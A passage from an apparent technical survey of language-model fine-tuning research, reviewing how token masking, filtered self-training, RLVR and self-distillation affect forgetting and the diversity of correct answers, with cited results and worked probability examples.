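The masked text has the same words in the same order as the ordinary human text, and none of them were written by the model. The only difference is which tokens count towards the loss, so self-generation cannot be necessary for the protection.

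In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied correctness while keeping the text familiar by training Llama only on its own incorrect Python solutions. Its Python score fell from 59.3% to 56.1%, but its GSM8K score rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. After training on correct human solutions, its GSM8K score was 18.5%. Correctness mattered for the trained task but had very little effect on the others.

The text also has to be familiar to the particular model being trained. When the larger Gemma 2 9B selected which tokens to mask for the 2B model, the 2B model's scores fell by 3.8% on other tasks and 7.3% on Python. Neither score fell when the 2B model selected the tokens itself.

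Masking prevented forgetting but did not preserve the variety of the model's answers. Wu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 100 MATH questions and measured their overlap in wording with self-BLEU, a score that is higher for more similar texts. The score rose from 20 to about 40 after training on Python solutions, with or without masking.

### How much of the protection comes from familiarity

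Masking also reduces the number of tokens the model trains on, which could itself prevent forgetting. To check this, Wu and colleagues masked a random quarter of tokens instead. This did not protect Llama, whose loss on other tasks was 40%. But with Gemma, random masking cut the loss from 38.2% to 8.6%, and masking the most familiar quarter cut it to 7.9%, so most of the benefit for Gemma did not depend on which tokens they masked.

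*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) also suggests that the number of tokens trained on matters. Ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-3-8B on science questions lowered its scores on four other benchmarks by an average of 6.6 points. At one setting, a token-masking method intended to save memory reduced this drop to 1.5 points and gave a better score on the science questions than ordinary fine-tuning. At a stricter setting, the drop was 0.1 points, but the model also learned less.

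The damage in Wu and colleagues' experiments also depended heavily on the learning rate. At a rate 200 times lower, training Llama on ordinary human text reduced its scores on other tasks by 1.6% instead of 34.7%, and its Python score rose slightly. Masking still did better at the lower rate, but its advantage on other tasks shrank from about 35 percentage points to 3. The main comparison is therefore with a training run that was failing even at the task it was meant to teach. In some cases, ordinary human text did no harm. Gemma 2 9B improved by 4.7% on other tasks after training on it, compared with 2.6% after masking.

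Some of the apparent forgetting may be a loss of formatting habits. Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K fell from 31.7% to zero after it was trained on human solutions to MATH problems. A model just trained on competition mathematics could probably still solve some of GSM8K's 1,319 school problems, but answers had to follow a set format, which the model had probably stopped using. Training on familiar text would protect such habits whether or not it protected deeper abilities.

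Wu and colleagues suggest that familiar text protects a model because it changes the weights less. Training on human Python solutions changed Llama's weights by 17.75, compared with 6.53 for self-generated solutions and 0.55 for masked human text. But the size of the change alone does not determine forgetting. In Gemma, human and rewritten solutions changed the weights almost equally (5.69 and 5.78), while the loss on other tasks was 38.2% with human solutions and 3.2% with rewritten ones. Self-generated text also changed Llama's weights about 12 times as much as masked text, with equally little forgetting, so the two may protect the model in different ways.

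They also used weight decay and dropout, two standard methods of limiting overfitting, to keep the weight changes from training on ordinary human text about as small as those from training on masked text. Llama still lost between 3.5% and 11.2% on other tasks. With a penalty on KL divergence from the base model, it lost only 0.2%. This fits a rival explanation that forgetting depends on how far the model's output distribution moves. In the run with the KL penalty, the weight change rounded to zero, yet the Python score rose by 2.2%, so the gain of 3.2% with masking may be mostly noise.

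### Later tests of the explanation

In 2026, Diao and colleagues reproduced the masking result with newer models and machine-written text. They fine-tuned models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions by a much larger Qwen model. They argue that training on a low-probability token is harmful mainly when the model is confident in a different token, a case they call a "confident conflict".

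When the target token has a probability of 0.01, the sizes of the pushes add up to 1.98, however the model distributes the remaining probability. If it gives 0.97 to one other token, nearly half of that total goes into suppressing a single token that the model strongly expected. If it instead spreads the remaining 0.99 evenly over 99 tokens, training pushes each of them down only slightly.

Diao and colleagues first masked the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, which nearly eliminated forgetting. They then tried a softer method that multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's prediction at that point, scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows the change in average score on three general benchmarks, in points. DFT, an existing method, multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability.

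| Model | Ordinary SFT | Weighted by probability (DFT) | Weighted by entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −3.2 | −4.1 | −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B | −6.0 | −8.4 | −3.9 |

DFT applies the familiarity view most directly, since it weights tokens in proportion to their probability. Yet it increased forgetting in two of the three models, which is evidence against the simplest version of the view. Weighting by entropy reduced forgetting in all three and kept mathematics scores within about a point of ordinary SFT's.

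Diao and colleagues give uncertain positions the most weight, but *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) masks tokens where the model is uncertain and the training text departs from its predictions. With Qwen3-4B, this masking raised average pass@1 by only 0.7 points over ordinary SFT but pass@32 by 5.1. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. Masking where the model is confident may prevent forgetting, while masking where it is uncertain may preserve a variety of approaches.

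### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

Researchers also use perplexity to choose between whole responses, but padding can make a response's perplexity misleadingly low. Suppose a 20-token solution has an average negative log-probability of 1, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. Adding 60 tokens of predictable padding, with an average of 0.05, lowers the perplexity to 1.3, even though the original 20 tokens are as surprising as before. Masking avoids this problem because it treats each token separately.

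Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step and repetitive answers often had low perplexity without being better for training. For Qwen2.5-7B on one tool-use task, step-by-step answers had slightly lower perplexity than Claude's direct answers (3.02 versus 3.14), but the model scored 41.0% after training on the step-by-step answers and 46.1% after training on the direct ones.

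Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, measures the perplexity of a candidate response after one of the model's own answers to a different question has been put in the prompt as an example of style. A response in a different style therefore scores worse. In the tool-use case, this reversed the ranking and put the better training text first. Across all their tasks, they used 50 sample responses to choose between ways of generating training data, which gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average method and about 63.5% for the best single method. The choice of method mattered most on tasks where additional training data helped a lot.

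### What familiar text cannot teach

A filter that removes surprising tokens will also remove new facts. A model that has never seen the name of a newly elected president will give that name a low probability, however familiar the rest of the sentence is, so the filter will remove it. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) points out that a low probability may mean either that a token conflicts with what the model knows or that the model has a gap that training should fill. Diao and colleagues accept that their method is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts and would also protect confident errors.

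Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, propose giving the most weight to tokens of middling probability. Their weight for a token with probability p is

p × [log(0.93/0.07) − log(p/(1 − p))]

or zero if this is negative. The constant 0.93 is close to the average probability that their models gave to tokens in their own correct responses. The table compares the weights that four methods give to a token's loss.

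| Token's probability | Ordinary SFT | Masking below 0.4 | DFT | InfoSFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The harm from favouring familiar tokens, as DFT does, was clearest when a model had a lot to learn. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 3.2% of a set of MATH problems before training. Ordinary SFT raised this to 24.0%, DFT to 15.5% and InfoSFT to 27.8%. With eight attempts per problem, the scores were 57.4%, 29.6% and 58.8% respectively. In the Qwen mathematics models, DFT also drove output entropy towards zero.

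Even InfoSFT did worse than ordinary SFT when the training text had an unfamiliar format. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, which begin with a special marker that Qwen rarely produces. On a set of competition problems, Qwen's score rose from 43.7% to 52.4% with ordinary SFT and to 47.5% with InfoSFT, but fell to 38.1% with DFT. Both weighted methods gave the marker too little weight for the model to learn the format. One pass of ordinary SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave the best results on the harder AIME problems, because the first pass had made the new format familiar.

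Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested new facts directly, using questions about news from after the models' training data ended. The models could answer at most 1.5% of these questions beforehand. One method was an on-policy form of context-guided self-distillation, with the correct answer as the extra information. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the news questions, followed by the average number of points lost on five general benchmarks.

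| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SFT | 36.8%, 7.0 | 35.5%, 7.3 | 48.3%, 5.5 |
| Self-distillation on the model's own answers | 10.3%, 4.7 | 7.8%, 4.5 | 5.8%, 0.8 |
| Self-distillation on the reference answers | 38.0%, 6.5 | 38.8%, 7.7 | 45.8%, 4.1 |

Training on the models' own answers caused the least forgetting, but the models also learned very little. Their answers were mostly wrong, and a hint about the correct answer is of limited use when a model is already partway through a wrong one.

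Zhu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, applies the same technique to the text of the reference answer. It trains the model towards a full set of probabilities at each token, so plausible alternatives, such as "mass" for "weight", keep some probability. The models learned about as much news with this method as with ordinary SFT, but the reduction in forgetting was small, and Qwen3-4B forgot slightly more. In a separate test on tool-use data, Zhu and colleagues looked at positions where the model remained unsure even after seeing the reference. Ordinary SFT raised the average probability of the reference token at those positions from 0.10 to 0.94, and their method raised it to 0.86.

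## Does keeping only correct samples reduce variety among correct answers?

In principle, keeping only correct samples need not reduce variety among correct answers. Suppose a model answers a question with correct solution A 40% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time, and wrong solutions the other 50%. A perfect verifier removes the wrong solutions, and a model that learns the remaining distribution exactly gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. A is still four times as likely as B, and the model's output as a whole is less varied only because it no longer includes wrong solutions.

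Filtering preserves the ratios among any number of correct answers, because it divides all their probabilities by the same number (here 0.5). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also preserves these ratios at its optimum. The optimal model multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales, as in sharpening, but the reward is now for correctness, so all correct answers get the same multiplier, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and a penalty strength β of 1, the probabilities in the example become 58% for A, 15% for B and 27% for wrong answers, and the ratio of A to B is still four to one.

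### What breaks the ratios in practice

Real training uses a limited number of samples. With four samples, the chance of missing B is 0.9⁴, or 66%, while the chance of missing A is 13%. The accepted solutions include both A and B for 28% of such questions.

B's expected share of the accepted solutions is still 20%, so this is noise, not bias. But noise reduces variety, as it does in unfiltered training. If the model perfectly fits the accepted solutions, then on questions with at least one such solution, the chance that two of its correct answers differ drops from 0.32 to 0.14 on average in one round. If the model then draws four samples per round from its new distribution, this chance falls by another quarter each round, reaching 0.04 after the fifth.

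Filtering also changes the mix of questions in the training data. Suppose a model solves easy questions 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time. With four samples each, an easy question yields 3.6 accepted solutions on average and a hard one 0.4. If there are equal numbers of each, 90% of the training data comes from easy questions. Capping the number of solutions per question helps only partly, since 66% of the hard questions have no accepted solution.

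Imbalance between questions can affect variety within them, because the model uses the same weights to answer every question. If easy questions mostly call for algebra and hard ones for geometry, the training set is mostly algebra, and the model may start to use algebra where it previously tried both. More rounds can strengthen this tendency. But shared weights also help to preserve B, as they do in unfiltered training, so real models should lose variety more slowly than the calculation above suggests.

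### Evidence from repeated fine-tuning

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, measured variety among correct answers directly. They first fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the reference answers to four sets of questions, on common sense, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. In each later round, they used the current model to generate 50 answers to every training question, then sorted these into correct and incorrect using an answer key or tests.

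They compared three ways of using these answers: SFT on the correct ones, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and alternating between the two. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one. All three methods raised pass@1, although the gains mostly levelled off after four or five rounds. With repeated SFT, for example, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 12.3 points to 53.9%.

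Variety fell under all three methods. The researchers tracked this only in Mistral-7B, using distinct n-grams, SBERT diversity and, for school mathematics, the share of unique equations. Each measure declined over the rounds among both correct and incorrect answers. DPO preserved slightly more semantic diversity than SFT.

Wu, Li and Liu call this pattern "self-improvement reversal", and they found it on unfamiliar problems too. They trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy dropped with repeated SFT and with the alternating method but rose with DPO. Even with DPO, the relative gap between the easiest and hardest problems widened. They interpret this as a trade-off in which the model gets better at easy problems and worse at hard ones, though a relative gap can also widen when hard problems improve less than easy ones.

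They also picked out the test problems that the first fine-tuned model got wrong but a later model got right in its single most likely answer. The first model solved nearly all of these when given up to 64 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The base model solved all 29 newly correct GSM8K problems within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Filtered training seems to have increased the frequency of correct answers that the earlier models could already produce.

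The experiments by Wu, Li and Liu cannot show that filtering caused the fall in diversity, because long fine-tuning can narrow a model even on data it didn't generate. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on solutions to rephrased mathematics problems from an existing dataset. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Gemma's 100 sampled solutions to each GSM8K test question became less varied in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and meaning, as the model converged towards a single line of reasoning for each question.

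Pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises if a model's successes become concentrated on certain questions, as in the earlier comparison of two models. Dang and colleagues proved an upper bound on pass@k that falls as the variance of success rates across questions increases, and observed this variance growing during fine-tuning.

Their remedy is to average the weights of two versions of the model, one saved after the first epoch and one saved later. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the final model and a higher pass@k than the early one. Raising the sampling temperature also increased pass@k, but by less, and it lowered accuracy. When majority voting or a reward model chose among attempts at MATH problems, the averaged Gemma model beat the final version by 5% to 7%. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data. *Assessing Diversity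 Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), a workshop version of the same research, reports that neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement alone restored pass@k.

Part of the lost pass@k comes from the model repeating its most likely answer when correct answers still have some probability. On GSM8K, ordinary sampling from Gemma gave a pass@2 of at most 0.57 and a pass@4 of at most 0.67. Trying the model's two or four most likely distinct answers instead would have given 0.76 and 0.83.

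### How reinforcement learning favours one correct answer

On-policy reinforcement learning can distort the ratios between correct answers even with unlimited samples. REINFORCE, the simplest version, raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. In the example with 40% A, 10% B and 50% wrong, and a reward of 1 for correct answers, the average gradient is +0.20 for A's logit, +0.05 for B's and −0.25 for the wrong answer's. A's gradient is four times B's because A is sampled four times as often.

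These pushes increase the gap between A and B. If we follow them in small steps until the wrong answer falls to 5%, A ends at about 88.5% and B at about 6.5%, a ratio of about 14 to 1. B is then rarer than it was in the base model, although every sample of B earned full reward. SFT on a fixed set of filtered answers has a target, so its pushes stop when the model reaches 80% A and 20% B.

Dang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a question with several equally good answers and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, REINFORCE and a simplified GRPO both end with all the probability on a single good answer. Whichever answer gets ahead through random sampling is then sampled more often, so it receives more reinforcement. With a KL penalty, REINFORCE converges to a distribution in which the good answers' probabilities keep their original ratios.

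Adding a penalty did not have this benefit in the one large-scale test described here. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a small KL penalty to GRPO, which left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. The theorem covers the end of training on a single question whose probabilities can be adjusted independently. A network trains on thousands of questions with shared weights, and its training usually stops much earlier.

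### The dispute over pass@k

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an answer key or a set of tests provides the reward. Researchers have long disputed whether RLVR allows models to solve new problems, mostly using pass@k at large k as evidence. This measure reflects variety among correct answers only indirectly. At large k, it falls only when correct answers to some questions become very rare or disappear, so a model can lose one correct solution without lowering its pass@k if it keeps another.

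Yue and colleagues found that RLVR training reduced the range of problems that models could solve when given many attempts. They compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

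On AIME 2024, one base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. The trained model's solutions to two of these problems also had low perplexity under the base model. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly reuses reasoning that the base model already has. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested. Lower entropy explained only part of the gap between the trained and base models, since raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy did not close it.

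In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also found that, across the models they studied, more questions lost a verified solution than gained one. In some models, average token entropy rose while the entropy of final answers fell.

#### Lucky guesses

One objection is that base models do well at large k by guessing. A model that solves each problem only 2% of the time has a pass@256 of 0.99. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems for which at least a proportion τ of the model's answers are correct. This model would score zero at τ = 0.1. But Cover@τ measures reliability, which both sides agree RLVR improves, and it cannot show whether rare correct solutions survive.

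Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) address guessing more directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They had another model check the reasoning, and counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning and the answer were both right. On this measure, an RLVR-trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than its base model at values of k up to 1,024. They also prove that if correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does, GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average. The theorem treats all correct reasoning as one category, so it doesn't rule out a loss of variety within that category.

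Guessing does not explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing every unit test by luck is nearly impossible. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25.

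#### Too much training on solved problems

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but attribute this to how researchers allocate training across questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, with eight attempts at each question per epoch. The share of training weight on questions the model answered correctly in at least seven of the eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

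Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during this training, but a larger number became unsolvable. Some of these changes must be chance, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% goes unsolved in 256 attempts 77% of the time. A second experiment is more persuasive. It updated the model only on questions where all eight attempts were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With no correct attempts to reinforce, the training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which moved probability to all other answers.

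Their full method gives most weight to questions with no correct attempts and ignores those with four or more correct out of eight. It raised pass@1 by 2.5 to 12.7 points over the base model, and the table shows it also preserved pass@256.

| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | Weighted towards unsolved questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
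| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The gain on AIME is three problems out of 30. The method also gives correct answers less weight, which recovered part of the loss when used alone.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers a related explanation for why models stop solving particular problems they could solve before. Exact optimisation with a KL penalty would raise the chance of success on every problem where it starts above zero, so the losses must come from limited sampling. If 1% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, a group of eight attempts will include no correct answer 92% of the time. If 5% are correct, this happens 66% of the time. When every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem under standard GRPO. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep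 changing the shared weights, and the rare correct answers may vanish before any are sampled.

Zhou tested applying ordinary GRPO only to problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts. On the other problems, training only penalised divergence from the base model. Over three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, this improved both pass@1 and pass@k at large k compared with ordinary GRPO. Zhou's method protects the model's existing answers to unsolved problems, whereas Chen, Zheng and colleagues train hardest on those problems. Both methods limit the damage from training on easier problems.

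#### Longer training and new problems

Supporters of prolonged training argue that most experiments stop too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages. In the first, the model exploits answers that already have high probability, which can narrow the range of answers it gives. If training continues, the model starts to explore other answers and can solve new problems.

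Longer training was harmful in experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, so duration alone is not enough. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained for 20 epochs on the same questions, most of which the model could already answer. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) instead had the model create new variations of its training problems, which kept entropy stable and raised pass@k at values of k up to 1,024. The supply of suitable problems may therefore matter more than the number of training steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that when every attempt at a problem fails, standard RLVR has no successful reasoning to reinforce.

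*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a clear case of expansion. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programs. The starting model, which had already been through SFT, solved 85.7% of test problems within 256 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 96.3%, and the trained model did better with eight attempts (88.2%) than the starting model did with 256. Within 256 attempts, 33 problems were solved only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. The starting model had not caught up by 256 attempts, though it might have solved more of the 33 with thousands.

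The range of strategies in the starting model also affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions that reasoned forwards, backwards or in a mixture of the two, then applied reinforcement learning on harder problems. Of the two models that knew only one strategy, one levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the other at about 50%. The model that knew both did better, because reinforcement learning taught it which strategy suited each type of problem. Its choices became less varied on any one problem, which was an improvement, but only possible because it started with both strategies.

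### Why context-guided self-distillation can narrow a model further

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced an on-policy version of context-guided self-distillation in which the extra information can be one of the model's own correct attempts, called a demonstration. The model acts as the teacher when it is given the demonstration and as the student when it is given only the question. The method averaged 70.2% accuracy on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for an improved version of GRPO.

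Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed that this method does not preserve the ratios among correct answers, even at its optimum. They assume that the teacher is the fixed base model, p₀, with a demonstration d in its prompt. The objective is the average reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher, plus β times the KL divergence from the student to the base model. The optimal student is

p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(average of i(y; d) / (1 + β))

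where the average is over demonstrations and

i(y; d) = log [p₀(y | x, d) / p₀(y | x)].

The quantity i(y; d) is the pointwise conditional mutual information between the answer and the demonstration. It is positive if seeing the demonstration makes the answer more likely, and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Each correct answer's multiplier here depends on how much the demonstrations support that answer, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives every correct answer the same multiplier.

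Likely answers tend to gain more because they also supply more of the demonstrations. The earlier model answers A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and incorrectly 50% of the time. If we draw demonstrations only from its correct answers, 80% show A and 20% show B. Suppose training on these demonstrations changes the model's probabilities as follows.

| Prompt | A | B | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
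| No demonstration | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Demonstration of A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Demonstration of B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A demonstration of B multiplies B's probability by five, while a demonstration of A doubles A's. But demonstrations of A are four times as common, so the average of i is 0.55 for A and 0.32 for B. With β = 0, the optimal student gives A 75% of the time and B 15%, so their ratio rises from 4 to 5. With β = 1, the ratio rises to 4.5, so the KL penalty weakens the effect without removing it. In practice the teacher usually changes along with the student. Later demonstrations then contain even more of A, and the effect can build up.

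Under this formula, whether narrowing occurs depends on how strongly the model responds to unusual demonstrations. If a demonstration of B instead raised B to 0.90 and cut A to 0.05, the ratio at β = 0 would fall to 3.

#### Finding paths through graphs

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested for lost variety with a task in which they could count strategies exactly. Each prompt describes a graph with several chains of nodes leading out from a central starting node. The nodes in each chain belong to one concept, such as birds or fruits, and the chain ends in a shape. Two of the endpoints are valid targets. In the training graphs, some valid paths have 11 nodes and others have 15, so a model can succeed by learning only the short ones.

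Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 16,000 graphs with self-distillation, GRPO, or GRPO plus a reward for attempts that used different concepts from the others. The self-distilled model did well on a single attempt at familiar graphs and had the best pass@1 on larger ones, but further attempts solved few additional graphs. Across 64 attempts at each graph, it visited the fewest concepts. Ordinary GRPO also had fairly low variety by this measure, and adding the diversity reward raised it considerably.

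The largest difference appeared on a test where edges were missing on the way to one of the two targets, leaving fewer valid paths. The self-distilled model failed this test completely because it had learned to rely on the easy routes.

The researchers took demonstrations from other models with increasing levels of diversity, but every self-distilled student still had low diversity. The formula for the optimum does not by itself predict this, since in the first worked example equal numbers of A and B demonstrations would lower the ratio to 2.5. Something in training other than the choice of demonstrations probably contributed to the narrowing.

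#### Science questions

The science comparison with GRPO used multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The table gives averages over the four subjects and three training runs.

| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Gain from extra attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 11.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% | 6.0 points |
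| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% | 22.0 points |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% | 6.4 points |

Self-distillation had a clear advantage on the first attempt only with Olmo, but GRPO had a clear advantage after 16 attempts (pass@16) with both models. The contrast was largest for Olmo in biology, where extra attempts raised the score from 50.2% to 80.9% after GRPO, but only from 53.4% to 56.4% after self-distillation. In materials science, however, self-distilled Olmo was ahead on both the first attempt and pass@16. Averaging the feedback from three teachers, each with a different demonstration, did not improve pass@16.

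These results are weaker evidence about variety among correct answers than the graph results. A multiple-choice question has only one correct option, so a model can raise its pass@16 by varying which option it picks, including wrong ones. Some of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from guessing less consistently. The graph task instead counts different routes to a target.

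## Is lost variety due to the training method or to the data?

Training methods usually differ both in where their responses come from and in how they use them. SFT often uses text written by people or other models, whereas on-policy reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples. If a model's outputs are less varied after one method than after the other, either difference could be the cause.

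### An early comparison of methods

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with two methods that use a reward model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the SFT model further on its own samples, which the reward model scores. Best-of-16 samples 16 responses from the SFT model for each prompt and returns the highest-scoring one, without further training. For summarisation, they trained LLaMA-7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. For instruction following, they used existing models built in a similar way.

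GPT-4, acting as judge, rated RLHF and best-of-16 above SFT on both familiar and shifted prompts, but the two methods did not always hold up better than SFT when the prompts changed. In summarisation, performance fell by about the same amount for all three methods when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. In instruction following, RLHF's win rate over SFT in GPT-4's direct comparisons was about 3.5 percentage points higher on a new collection of instructions than on familiar ones. On harder instructions with several steps, RLHF's score dropped much less than SFT's.

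A small check against human judgement weakens the result for news. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference on six of 25 articles (24%) and the SFT summary on two (8%). Human raters preferred each summary to the reference 30% of the time.

The fall in variety was much larger. Kirk and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT models of five sizes. For 16 summaries of the same post, the largest model's SBERT diversity was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF, while its EAD was 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF. The smaller models showed the same pattern. Across different posts, however, the largest model's SBERT diversity was 0.73 after either method. After RLHF, it wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as after SFT. In LLaMA and most of the smaller OPT models, variety across posts also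 fell, but by less than variety among summaries of the same post.

They found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following, possibly because their measures suit short responses better than long ones. The summarisation result doesn't show whether the training method or the data reduced variety, because both differed between the models. The SFT model learned from human summaries, while the RLHF model learned from its own summaries and a reward.

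### Three branches of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two by following Olmo 3 through its training. Its developers released the 7-billion-parameter pretrained model and 12 later versions from three branches:

- The Think branch starts with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
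- The Instruct branch starts from the Think model after SFT. It then has its own SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The RL-Zero branch applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Its six versions differ in their rewards, which cover mathematics, programming, following instructions or a general mixture, and in how long they trained.

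The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions about values. The table shows the change in SBERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's score, averaged over the tasks.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
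| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT raised diversity in the Instruct branch from 38% of the original to 62%. The branch started from the Think model after SFT, which had already reduced diversity, and its own SFT used broader data. The same method therefore lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another. Diversity still fell on two of the 15 tasks during the Instruct SFT, and DPO then removed most of the gain. The finished Think and Instruct models were about equally uniform.

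The Think model's loss of diversity was especially large on questions without one right answer. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, it lost 78% of the pretrained model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that two teachers cannot represent the range of views such questions call for, but their measures cannot show which views disappeared.

#### Removed errors and real narrowing

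Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. For the finished Instruct model, the table separates this part of the loss from real narrowing, using SBERT diversity on the six tasks with checkable answers.

| Task | All outputs, before and after | Correct outputs, before and after | Share of the fall due to narrowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.172, 0.078 | 0.135, 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146, 0.057 | 0.119, 0.057 | 70% |
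| MATH geometry | 0.198, 0.101 | 0.145, 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349, 0.154 | 0.333, 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291, 0.069 | 0.196, 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411, 0.093 | 0.123, 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the lost variety came from incorrect programs on HumanEval, but from responses that had followed the instructions on IFEval. Karouzos and colleagues write that narrowing accounts for only 38% of the fall on MBPP, but judging from their scores, 38% appears to be the share due to removed errors.

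Narrowing among correct answers makes majority voting less useful, because voting works best when attempts fail in different ways. On GSM8K, voting over 16 attempts raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the finished Think model's by 0.4. Most of that difference arose because the Think model was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve.

#### Switching off the reasoning

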